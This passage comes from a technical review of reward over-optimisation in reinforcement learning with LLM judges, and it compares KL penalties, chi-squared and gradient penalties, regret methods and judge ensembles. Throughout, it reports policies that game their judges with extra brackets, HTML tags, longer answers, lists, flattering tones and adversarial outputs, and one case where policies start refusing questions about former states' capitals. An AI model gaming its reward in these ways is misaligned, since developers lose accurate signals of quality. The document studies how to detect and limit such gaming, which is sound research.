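Zhou repeated the procedure five times with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, and exploitation appeared in only three of the runs. Acceptance rose by 0.16 to 0.21 in those runs, with no significant change in accuracy, and did not rise in the other two.

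Selection alone can also widen the gap between how often a judge accepts programs and how often they pass their tests. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judged them itself. Picking one of the programs it rated highest, instead of one at random, widened the gap from 0.20 to 0.59, while the pass rate rose only from 0.27 to 0.29.

### Rise and fall, or no rise at all

Both patterns can come from the same process. A reward that depends on acceptance favours correct answers only to the extent that the judge accepts them more often than wrong ones. In Zhou's main experiment, the difference between these two acceptance rates shrank from 0.31 to 0.06, leaving almost no incentive to be correct. Whether accuracy rises first probably depends on how much the policy can learn before the difference shrinks. The policy of Kenton and colleagues had a lot to learn, since rewarding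 correct answers directly raised its accuracy from below 67% to 77%. The policies of Wang and Zhou gained at most about five points from such a reward, and their judges already accepted many wrong answers at the start.

A developer who can measure quality can stop training at the peak when quality rises and then falls. If quality never rises, the developer needs a better reward, because the best checkpoint is the untrained policy. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning cannot properly describe this second case, since with a positive $\beta$ it always predicts some initial gain. They warn that the formula probably fails close to the starting point.

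### Checks that reveal exploitation

The most reliable check for over-optimisation is a set of correct answers that neither the judge nor the policy sees. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, calculates the true reward alongside the proxy throughout training but does not use it to update the policy. This shows over-optimisation as soon as the two rewards diverge. Researchers also need comparison runs to identify exploitation that never improved accuracy, because flat accuracy could also mean that the policy had nothing left to learn. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compares training on each reward with training on random rewards and on an answer key.

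A second judge is a weaker check than correct answers. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges*, policies trained with reasoning judges earned very high scores from the gold judge, partly by producing adversarial outputs, according to Wang. A high gold score therefore does not rule out exploitation.

With correct answers available, researchers can also track how accurate the judge remains. Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness:

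$$\text{MCC} = (h - f)\,\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{q\,(1-q)}}$$

Here $h$ is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, $f$ is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, $p$ is the share of all answers that are correct, and $q$ is the share of all answers that the judge accepts. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 68 of these and 12 of the 30 wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.65. Later in training, 70 answers are still correct, but the judge now accepts 69 of them and 27 of the wrong ones, and the coefficient is 0.20. The policy's accuracy is unchanged, but the judge now barely distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. A falling coefficient can give early warning in a run where accuracy is still rising.

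Results by category can expose damage that an average hides. Yue and Vance's policies refused most questions about the capitals of former states, although their overall refusal rate barely changed. In Liu and colleagues' revision, the smaller model trained with cycle removal gained 6.7 points in the writing part of Arena-Hard but lost 0.2 in mathematics. The model could have learned a style that the judge favours, or it could have become a better writer. The larger model gained most in coding, which fits the style explanation less well.

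Many requests have no correct answer to check, and Kenton and colleagues point out that developers then cannot tell when to stop training. Some warning signs can be detected without labels. In their runs, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as the policy learned to exploit the judge. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking describes another approach, which alters the policy's answers during training and tests whether the judge's scores change more when the formatting is changed than when the content is damaged. KL divergence is less useful, since a policy can adopt a flattering tone without moving far from the reference policy.

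Developers can also test a judge before training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines which previously published exploits a policy discovers when it trains against a particular judge. Zhou's risk score, which needs no training run, multiplies the judge's initial false-positive rate by the policy's error rate, giving 0.51 for the main experiment. However, a list of known exploits omits new ones, and the initial false-positive rate describes the judge only on the answers the policy writes at the start.

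### Why the cycle rate reveals neither pattern

Under a single-score reward, the cycle rate is always zero. In Wang's experiments, it would have been zero both when the 3B judge accepted 27% of wrong answers and when it accepted 86%.

With a pairwise judge, the cycle rate could change during training, but the change would be hard to interpret. If every answer becomes equally convincing, the judge may declare more ties, which lowers the rate. The rate also falls if one feature, such as a confident tone, comes to decide every comparison, because the verdicts become more consistent. Either fall looks like an improvement in the judge. The rate could also rise just because the answers have become hard to tell apart.

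### The missing measurement

As of December 2026, no published study appears to track target quality throughout training when a program has removed preference cycles from the reward. Liu and colleagues reported benchmark scores only for selected checkpoints.

The experiment could train policies on mathematics problems with pairwise rewards, with and without cycle removal, and record their accuracy on hidden answers. It should also record how often the judge prefers a wrong answer to a correct one. This would not be expensive, since Wang's whole study used about 67 hours on A100 GPUs. Comparing every pair in a group of eight would raise the cost, because it takes 28 calls to the judge instead of eight, but the cost would still be modest.

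The closest evidence is a side experiment by Kenton and colleagues, in which the judge saw two solutions at a time instead of one. The policy exploited the resulting reward faster than the single-solution reward, because the judge chose between solutions using criteria other than correctness. If the judge applied those criteria consistently, its verdicts would contain few cycles to remove.

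## What KL penalties and other limits on the policy can do

Deleting cycles leaves a judge's consistent errors in the reward, but developers can still limit how far training moves the policy towards answers that exploit them. The usual limit is a KL penalty. Newer methods penalise rare answers more heavily, steer training away from narrow peaks in the reward, or penalise answers that a reward model represents in an unusual way.

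### The best policy under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

If the reward is fixed and the policy can take any probabilities, the maximum is at

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\, e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

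Suppose an answer that exploits the judge has a reference probability of 1% and a reward 2 points above all the others:

| $\beta$ | Factor relative to other answers | New probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 7% | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 36% | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 4.56 |

The penalty limits this movement but does not correct the ranking. For any two answers A and B, the optimum multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$, which is above 1 whenever A has the higher reward. A larger $\beta$ brings this factor closer to 1 but never below it. The table would be the same if the rare answer were the only correct one, so the penalty suppresses an exploit and an equally rare improvement with the same reward to the same degree.

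Rare exploits incur only a small penalty. If the policy always gives an answer that has a 1% probability under the reference model, the KL divergence is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. At $\beta = 0.2$ the penalty is 0.92 points, less than half of what the policy gains in reward. For an answer with a reference probability of one in a million, the penalty is only three times as large.

The choice of $\beta$ can decide whether training helps at all. Take again the base policy that writes short wrong answers 50% of the time, medium-length correct ones 49% and very long wrong ones 1%, with proxy scores of 0, 2 and 3. The optimum for each weight is:

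| $\beta$ | Correct | Very long and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 49% | 1% |
| 1 | 84% | 5% |
| 0.65 | 88% | 8% |
| 0.25 | 47% | 53% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 99.8% |

Accuracy peaks at a weight of about 0.65, but the proxy reward keeps rising as the weight falls.

GRPO makes the KL weight $\beta$ harder to interpret, because it standardises the scores within each group. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers are long, and the judge scores long answers 0.1 points higher than short ones. With raw scores and $\beta = 1$, the best policy writes long answers 52.5% of the time. If GRPO standardises the scores in groups of eight, the 0.1-point gap produces advantages as large as any bigger gap would. With $\beta$ still at 1, the average update and the penalty then balance only when 91% of the answers are long. At $\beta = 0.4$ they balance at 99.9%, and at the 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*,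 at practically 100%. Scoring each answer by its wins minus its losses within the group gives the same advantages, so these figures also apply to a pairwise judge that always prefers the longer answer.

### The penalty as early stopping

In 2022, Gao and colleagues tested several KL penalty weights with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the penalty weight. A penalty made the gold score level off sooner, but stopping an unpenalised run at the same distance would have worked as well.

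The penalised runs also had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, so the researchers set the penalty weight to zero in all their other reinforcement learning experiments. They warned that the result might be sensitive to the training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, also discourages large steps away from a recent version of the policy, which slows the drift from the initial one. They could not explain why this indirect limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

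If a penalty works like early stopping, it can only preserve a peak in quality that training already reaches, so it would not help a policy like Zhou's, whose accuracy never rose.

Divergence is also a poor measure of harm. Gao and colleagues point out that a very small but well-targeted change can alter a policy's behaviour substantially. Yue and Vance's policies, for example, stopped naming the capitals of former states despite a KL penalty of weight 0.2. A tight limit may even favour crude exploits. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, models whose capacity was limited by their size or by a small KL budget relied more on simple features such as length.

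### Rare errors, common errors and heavy tails

There is a sense in which a small divergence does protect against a bad reward. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not the Wang and colleagues who studied image generators), apply a standard inequality to the proxy's errors. If $h(y)$ is the size of the error on answer $y$, then for every $\lambda > 0$

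$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h] \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big( D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\lambda h}\big]\Big)$$

In the first example, suppose the exploit's 2-point lead is entirely error and the judge's other scores are correct. For the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$, setting $\lambda = 1$ gives a bound of 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.14. The policy writes the exploit 7% of the time, so its average error is 0.07 × 2 = 0.14, which equals the bound. A small divergence therefore guarantees a small average error if the reference policy seldom writes answers that the judge scores wrongly.

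The guarantee is much weaker for common errors. If a judge overrates long answers by 2 points and half of the reference policy's answers are long, the average error is 1 point before training starts, and no KL penalty can reduce it.

The bound also fails if the average of $e^{\lambda h}$ is infinite for every $\lambda$, which happens when the errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

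Suppose that under the reference policy, the probability of a reward above $t$ is $t^{-3}$ for $t \ge 1$. One policy raises the probability of rewards above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%, which increases its average reward by about 15 points at a divergence of 0.15. Another raises the probability of rewards above a million to one in 100,000. It also gains about 15 points, but its divergence is only 0.0003. Both policies behave like the reference policy almost all the time, so true quality hardly changes unless it is heavy-tailed too. With an exponential tail, where the probability is $e^{-t}$, raising the same two probabilities to the same levels gains about 10 points each time at a divergence of about 10, so going further into the tail does not reduce the divergence.

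The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence. They also found little sign of heavy tails in practice. The scores that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha gave to a Llama model's answers were roughly normally distributed. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that wrote the best of these 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 but gain only about 0.02 points.

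The theorem does not apply to a cycle-free group ranking because the ranking's scores are bounded. In a group of eight, wins minus losses cannot exceed 7, and the group-relative advantage cannot exceed 2.65. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case.

They also proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the optimal policy's true quality without limit. This guarantee can't apply to a bounded reward either, because adding an independent error to an unbounded quality gives an unbounded proxy, and a group score is bounded. A reward can also be dangerous without extreme values, since the exploit in the first example took over the policy with a lead of 2 points.

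Errors that depend on quality can undo the guarantee even when they average zero. In a counterexample from the same paper, true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact for answers more than one standard deviation from the mean, but for the rest it adds noise with a variance of 4. The highest proxy scores then go almost entirely to answers near the mean that received large positive noise, so strong selection on the proxy brings the expected quality back to 0. Kwa and colleagues think that some dependence between error and quality explains why Gao and colleagues saw over-optimisation even though reward models seem to be light-tailed.

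Bounding a reward can also introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent with capped rewards, which would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

### Which reference policy?

A KL penalty limits drift only from the reference policy. The cycle-removal algorithm in *Taming the Judge*, by Liu and colleagues, replaces that reference with the current policy at the start of each iteration. The penalty therefore limits drift within an iteration but not the total drift from the original model.

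Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) show in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, for a fixed reward, $k$ iterations that each reach their optimum give the same result as a single run with a weight of $\beta/k$. Each iteration multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, so $k$ iterations multiply them by $e^{kr/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$, the exploit that starts at 1% reaches 7% after one iteration, 36% after two and 99.6% after five. The calculation is only a rough guide to Liu and colleagues' algorithm, because its scores depend on the other answers in the group, which change during training.

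Resets can nevertheless improve the policy. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a large reward model as the gold standard. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's summary to a reference summary:

| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
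| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The equivalence with a weaker penalty does not explain these gains. For Pythia 1B, no fixed penalty weight matched the resets, and neither did dividing the weight by the iteration number.

Ackermann and colleagues explain this by the training that continues after the reward stops rising within an iteration. In that phase, the policy settled where small changes in its parameters made little difference to the reward, and the proxy reward model agreed better with the gold model on the policy's answers. The next iteration therefore started where the reward was more accurate. To leave time for this, they usually reset the reference only every 200 steps. For Pythia 1B, they tried KL penalty weights of 0.2 to 0.4 with resets and 0.03 to 0.08 without.

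Resets don't help on every task. When the same researchers trained three Qwen2.5 models to follow general instructions, resets did slightly better than a fixed reference for the smallest model (17.4% against 16.9%) and worse for the other two (27.1% against 27.6%, and 49.2% against 52.8%). So resets don't necessarily cause exploitation, but frequent resets with a light penalty would allow a lot of drift.

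Resetting the reference policy leaves the reward model and its biases unchanged. By contrast, Gao and colleagues calculated that retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons at every stage should raise the final gold score, assuming their scaling law holds at each stage.

### A higher price for rare answers

The chi-squared divergence puts a much higher price on making a rare answer common:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - 1$$

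If a policy always writes the same answer, and the reference policy writes that answer 1% of the time, the KL divergence is 4.6 and the chi-squared divergence is 99. If the reference policy writes it one time in a million, they are 13.8 and 999,999.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan use this divergence to guarantee an improvement in the true reward. Let $c$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward on the reference policy's answers, and $\sigma$ the proxy's standard deviation on them. Training maximises

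$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_{\text{proxy}}] - \sigma\sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

A follow-up, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), gives the same weight, $\sigma\sqrt{1-c^2}$. This weight is zero when the correlation is perfect and grows as the correlation weakens.

The guarantee comes from splitting the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The remainder has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{1-c^2}$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can raise the remainder's average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$. If the proxy's average rises by more than this, the average true reward must have risen too.

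In the example with three kinds of answers, $c$ is 0.96 and $\sigma$ is 1.01, which gives a weight of 0.30. Writing only very long wrong answers raises the average proxy score by 1.99, but the penalty is 2.96, so this policy scores lower than the base policy on the objective. The best policy writes correct answers 94.5% of the time, compared with 88% under the best KL penalty.

The weight came directly from the formula, but the formula requires the reward's correlation with the true reward, which developers would have to estimate from human ratings or correct answers. The method also suppresses rare good answers as strongly as rare bad ones. Its guarantee requires a positive correlation, so it doesn't cover cases like the four answers of 100 to 400 words, where the correlation was negative.

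Laidlaw and colleagues tested their approach on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and reinforcement learning from human feedback. They measured divergence between occupancy measures, which record how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there. A separate network estimated the divergence during training. They found that chi-squared penalties were less sensitive to the choice of weight than KL penalties and often led to higher true reward.

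### Avoiding narrow peaks in the reward

Ackermann and colleagues' main proposal, gradient regularisation, does not hold the policy near a reference at all. They argue that many exploits are narrow peaks, such as an odd arrangement of brackets that happens to confuse a judge. Near a narrow peak, a small change in the policy's parameters changes the reward a lot. The method therefore penalises the squared length of the gradient of the average reward $J$ with respect to the parameters $\phi$:

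$$\max_{\phi}\; J(\phi) - \gamma\, \lVert \nabla_{\phi} J(\phi) \rVert^2$$

To apply the penalty, the program computes the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny step along it, and computes the gradient again. Dividing the difference between the two gradients by the step size shows how to change the parameters to make the slope gentler. The program uses the same sampled answers both times, so the method adds little computing time. In one set-up, an update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

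In one experiment, a language model supplied the reward. Qwen2.5 policies solved GSM8K problems, and a Qwen2.5-1.5B judge that could see the correct answer gave each solution a score from 1 to 5. The researchers repeated the training with a program that checked the answers instead. In both versions, correctness counted for at most 2 points of the final reward and formatting for up to 3. The table shows accuracy on test problems:

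| Method | Judge, 0.5B policy | Judge, 1.5B policy | Program, 0.5B policy | Program, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Without a penalty, the policy learned to fool the judge by adding extra brackets and new HTML tags, even though the judge was given the correct answer. The gradient norm rose as this began, so it could serve as a warning sign. The gradient penalty gave the best accuracy in every column of the results table, but policies trained with the judge were still much less accurate than those trained with the program.

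The comparison probably favours the gradient penalty somewhat. In these mathematics experiments, the researchers tuned neither the KL weight, which they set to 0.05, nor the strength of the gradient penalty, but they tried two learning rates for the gradient penalty. They ran three seeds only for the smaller policy.

The method is less promising for errors that remain after preference cycles are removed. A judge's preference for longer answers creates a broad slope in the reward rather than a narrow peak, so small changes to the policy barely affect how well it exploits that preference. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty could favour maxima that are flat but wrong. They did not see this happen, but their theory covers only errors at sharp peaks and assumes continuous actions rather than text.

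Dividing scores by the group's standard deviation might also make the length of the gradient a less reliable indicator of how sharp the reward is, because a trivial difference in reward then produces as large an update as an important one. Ackermann and colleagues used a version of GRPO without this division.

### Penalising unusual representations

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) measure the policy's drift using the reward model's internal representations instead of the policy's probabilities. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a short list of numbers, its latent representation. It is trained to keep information that predicts human preferences and discard the rest. Answers that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking tended to have latent representations far from those of the reference policy's answers.

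The researchers therefore subtract a penalty proportional to the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

Here $s$ is the answer's representation, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the reference answers' representations. The distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the reference answers vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An answer 0.5 above the mean on both has a distance of about 5, nearly all of it from the second feature.

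Miao and colleagues compared policies trained with the latent penalty against policies that used the same reward model with a KL penalty or no penalty. For Llama2-7B, GPT-4's verdicts on four sets of prompts were as follows (the remaining comparisons were ties):

| Prompts | Against KL penalty: won / lost | Against no penalty: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Helpful | 57.0% / 13.0% | 28.2% / 24.2% |
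| Anthropic-Harmless | 30.0% / 24.2% | 39.2% / 16.3% |
| AlpacaFarm | 40.6% / 18.6% | 28.6% / 27.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 31.5% / 27.3% | 41.3% / 18.1% |

On the helpfulness and general prompts (the first and third rows), the latent penalty was far ahead of the KL penalty but only slightly ahead of no penalty. On the two sets of safety prompts, the pattern reversed. The KL penalty seems to have made the policy safer but less helpful, and the latent penalty avoided most of that loss of helpfulness. GPT-4 supplied both these verdicts and the reward-hacking labels, so any bias it has could affect both.

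A language model that only returns verdicts has no such latent space, so developers using one as a pairwise judge would have to train an extra model. The penalty would also miss exploitation that stays within the normal range. If the reference policy already writes many 400-word answers, a policy that wrote only 400-word answers would receive little penalty, because the representations of those answers are ordinary.

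### Should developers drop the KL penalty?

Developers disagree about whether to keep the KL penalty. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the teams behind the language models GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 removed it for tasks with rule-based rewards so that the policy could move further from its starting point. The team behind Kimi K2 kept it for stability. Liu and colleagues note that Kimi K2's training also used pairwise comparisons by the model itself for subjective tasks such as creative writing.

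The GSM8K results suggest that whether to use a KL penalty depends on the reward. When a program checked the answers, the penalty lowered the smaller policy's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2% and made almost no difference to the larger policy's. When the judge scored the answers, the larger policy's accuracy was 55.5% with the penalty and 1.9% without it. A cycle-free reward from a judge is more like the second case, because removing cycles does not make the remaining verdicts correct.

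Wang, Liu and Blanchet raise a more fundamental objection to the penalty, arguing that holding the policy near a reference suppresses valuable improvements and leaves open what the policy should optimise. Their method instead assumes that the proxy's scores may be wrong and looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the gap between a policy's reward and that of the best policy under the same corrected scores.

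For a single prompt, suppose the corrections to all the answers' scores add up to at most $\delta$ in size. The worst-case regret is then

$$\delta + \max_i\,(r_i - \delta\,\pi_i) - \sum_i \pi_i r_i$$

With two answers that score 2 and 0, the best policy always writes the first as long as $\delta$ is at most 2. At $\delta = 4$ it writes the first 75% of the time, and for very large $\delta$ it approaches an even split. In the practical algorithm, a bonus added to the reward encourages this hedging. The method guards more strongly against errors in the reward as the policy's KL divergence from the initial model grows, because $\delta$ grows with it, but it doesn't penalise the divergence directly.

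Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-0.5B policy on a proxy reward model that agreed with a separate gold model on 85.7% of pairs. Averaged over five seeds, the regret method's gold reward peaked at 1.43 above the initial policy's, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. A version that maximised the worst-case reward instead of minimising regret reached only 0.79, because it was too cautious. An earlier version of InfoRM, without the latent penalty, reached 0.87, which suggests that Miao and colleagues' results may not carry over to other set-ups.

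None of these runs included an explicit KL penalty, so the experiment cannot show that the regret method beats a well-chosen penalty. Each figure is also the highest gold score reached during a run, and developers could not identify that peak without a gold model. Wang and colleagues observe that performance can deteriorate under every method after the policy drifts too far.

The regret method also depends on the proxy's ranking. In the two-answer example, the higher-scoring answer keeps the larger share at every finite $\delta$. Wang and colleagues prove that minimising regret does at least as well as maximising the worst-case reward if the proxy ranks the answers in their true order. A judge that consistently scores longer answers higher violates that condition, and hedging would then only slow the policy's shift towards the wrong answers.

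## What ensembles of reward models and judges can do

Limits on the policy don't change how the judge ranks answers. An ensemble combines several reward models or judges into one reward. The aim is to improve the ranking, since the others may not overrate an answer that one of them scores too highly. How well this works depends on how often they make the same mistakes.

### Three ways to combine scores

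The simplest way to combine the scores is to average them. Taking the minimum is stricter, because an answer needs a good score from every judge. A compromise is to take the average and subtract a penalty for disagreement, usually the variance of the scores times a chosen weight.

Suppose three judges score two answers from 0 to 10. A is the better answer, but B cites a made-up study that impresses the first judge:

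| Answer | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6.00 | 5 | 5.67 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 4 | 6.33 | 4 | 2.89 |

B has the higher mean, because the first judge's 10 outweighs the low scores from the other two. A has the higher minimum and the higher penalised mean. B's lead in the plain mean is small, but GRPO standardises the scores, so in a group of only these two answers B would get an advantage of 1 and A −1.

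The stricter rules can reject the better answer. If B were really better and only the first judge's score reflected that, the mean would be right and the other two rules wrong. No rule helps if the made-up study raises all three judges' scores. With scores of 10, 9 and 8, B has a mean of 9, a minimum of 8 and a penalised mean of 8.67, so it wins under every rule.

Taking the minimum also requires scores on a common scale, which Bradley–Terry reward models lack because only the differences between a model's own scores matter. Subtracting 6 from both of the first judge's scores changes none of its preferences, but the minimum becomes 1 for A and 4 for B, so B now ranks above A. The mean still puts B ahead by 0.33 points.

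### Early experiments with reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the gold-model experiments of Gao and colleagues using ensembles. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of answers, and in one version the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They then trained five small reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed, which changed the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data.

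In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles' final gold scores were higher than the average for single reward models, by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to 75% when they were noisy. Ensembles that used the minimum score or a variance penalty showed no over-optimisation, but those that used the mean score did over-optimise when the labels were noisy.

In reinforcement learning, the two stricter rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented over-optimisation for the 3,000 training steps, with no notable loss in gold score. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent it, and that weight lowered the gold score considerably. Ensembles with more than four or five members brought little further benefit.

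This set-up suited ensembles because the label errors were random. Human raters may also share a systematic preference, which every reward model trained on their labels can learn.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used real human preferences and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times per task. The resulting 25 reward models for each size and task had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, with standard deviations of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet on two of the three tasks, when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 answers, they gave the highest score to different answers more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement.

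This disagreement made ensembles useful. In best-of-$n$ sampling on Reddit summaries, the summaries chosen by the mean score of five separately pretrained reward models beat the initial policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five models with the same pretraining and 85.3% for a single model. The judge was a larger T5 model trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the ensemble's errors.

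Other errors survived even separate pretraining, because every member of the ensemble rewarded them and averaging therefore preserved them. Policies trained to be helpful came to write about half of their answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. In a task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers.

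Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement between reward models is a good guide to uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad answers, but a poor one far from the training data, where all the models can extrapolate in the same wrong way.

### The effective number of judges

The effect of similar errors on an average is easy to calculate. Let judge $j$'s error $e_j$ be its score minus the target quality. Suppose each of $J$ judges has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$. The variance of the averaged error contains $J$ variances and $J(J-1)$ covariances, all divided by $J^2$:

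$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{J_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

The effective number of judges, $J_{\text{eff}}$, is the number of independent judges whose average would be as accurate as the panel's. Nine judges with an error correlation of 0.4 count as $9/4.2$, or about 2.1, the same as three judges with a correlation of 0.2. As the number of judges $J$ grows, $J_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the error correlation, so a panel with a correlation of 0.4 can't count for more than 2.5 independent judges.

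*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit for the policy itself. The policy maximises the mean reward from $n$ models, minus a KL penalty, where all the models come from the same random training process. As $n$ grows, the policy's true reward approaches that of a policy optimised for the process's average reward, and the gap is at most of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the average reward favours long answers, a larger ensemble only brings the true reward closer to that of a policy that exploits this bias.

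Their bound also depends heavily on the KL weight $\beta$. For rewards between −1 and 1, it contains a factor that can be as large as $e^{2/\beta}/\beta$, which is 7.4 at $\beta = 1$ and about 110,000 at $\beta = 0.2$. So the guarantee is weakest when the penalty is light, which is when the policy has the most room to exploit errors. The paper reports no experiments with ensembles.

### How similar judges' errors are

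*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors correlate across nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. Over 1,000 items, the average error correlation was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more similar judges could not raise that number above about 2.6. The first five judges provided 90% of the 2.18.

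A majority vote among the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In a simulation where the judges kept their individual error rates but voted independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. The real panel gave a unanimous verdict on 319 items and was wrong on 9.1% of them. With independent errors, that rate would have been about 0.02%.

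Some of these errors may come from ambiguous questions on which the human majority is debatable. But the effective number was only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed. It was 1.99 on RewardBench, whose answer pairs have fixed correct choices and are more like the comparisons used in training. The panel was right 92.7% of the time on RewardBench, and the best single judge was right 95.5% of the time.

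Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. Pairs from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. With one exception, methods that weight judges by estimated reliability closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. The exception did better on RewardBench but fell below a simple majority vote on another dataset.

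### How search magnifies the remaining error

An average error can be harmless until an algorithm starts looking for answers with high scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, bound the damage when best-of-$n$ sampling uses the panel's average score to choose among $K$ answers. Let $v$ be the variance of the averaged error, and suppose that its tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Leaving out any amount by which the panel overrates all answers to the prompt equally, which cannot affect the choice, the expected overstatement of the selected answer's quality is at most

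$$\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

The logarithm comes from bounding the probability that any of the $K$ answers has a large error. Each answer's error exceeds $t$ with probability at most $e^{-t^2/2v}$, so the probability that at least one error exceeds $t$ is at most $Ke^{-t^2/2v}$. This bound is below 1 only when $t$ exceeds $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$.

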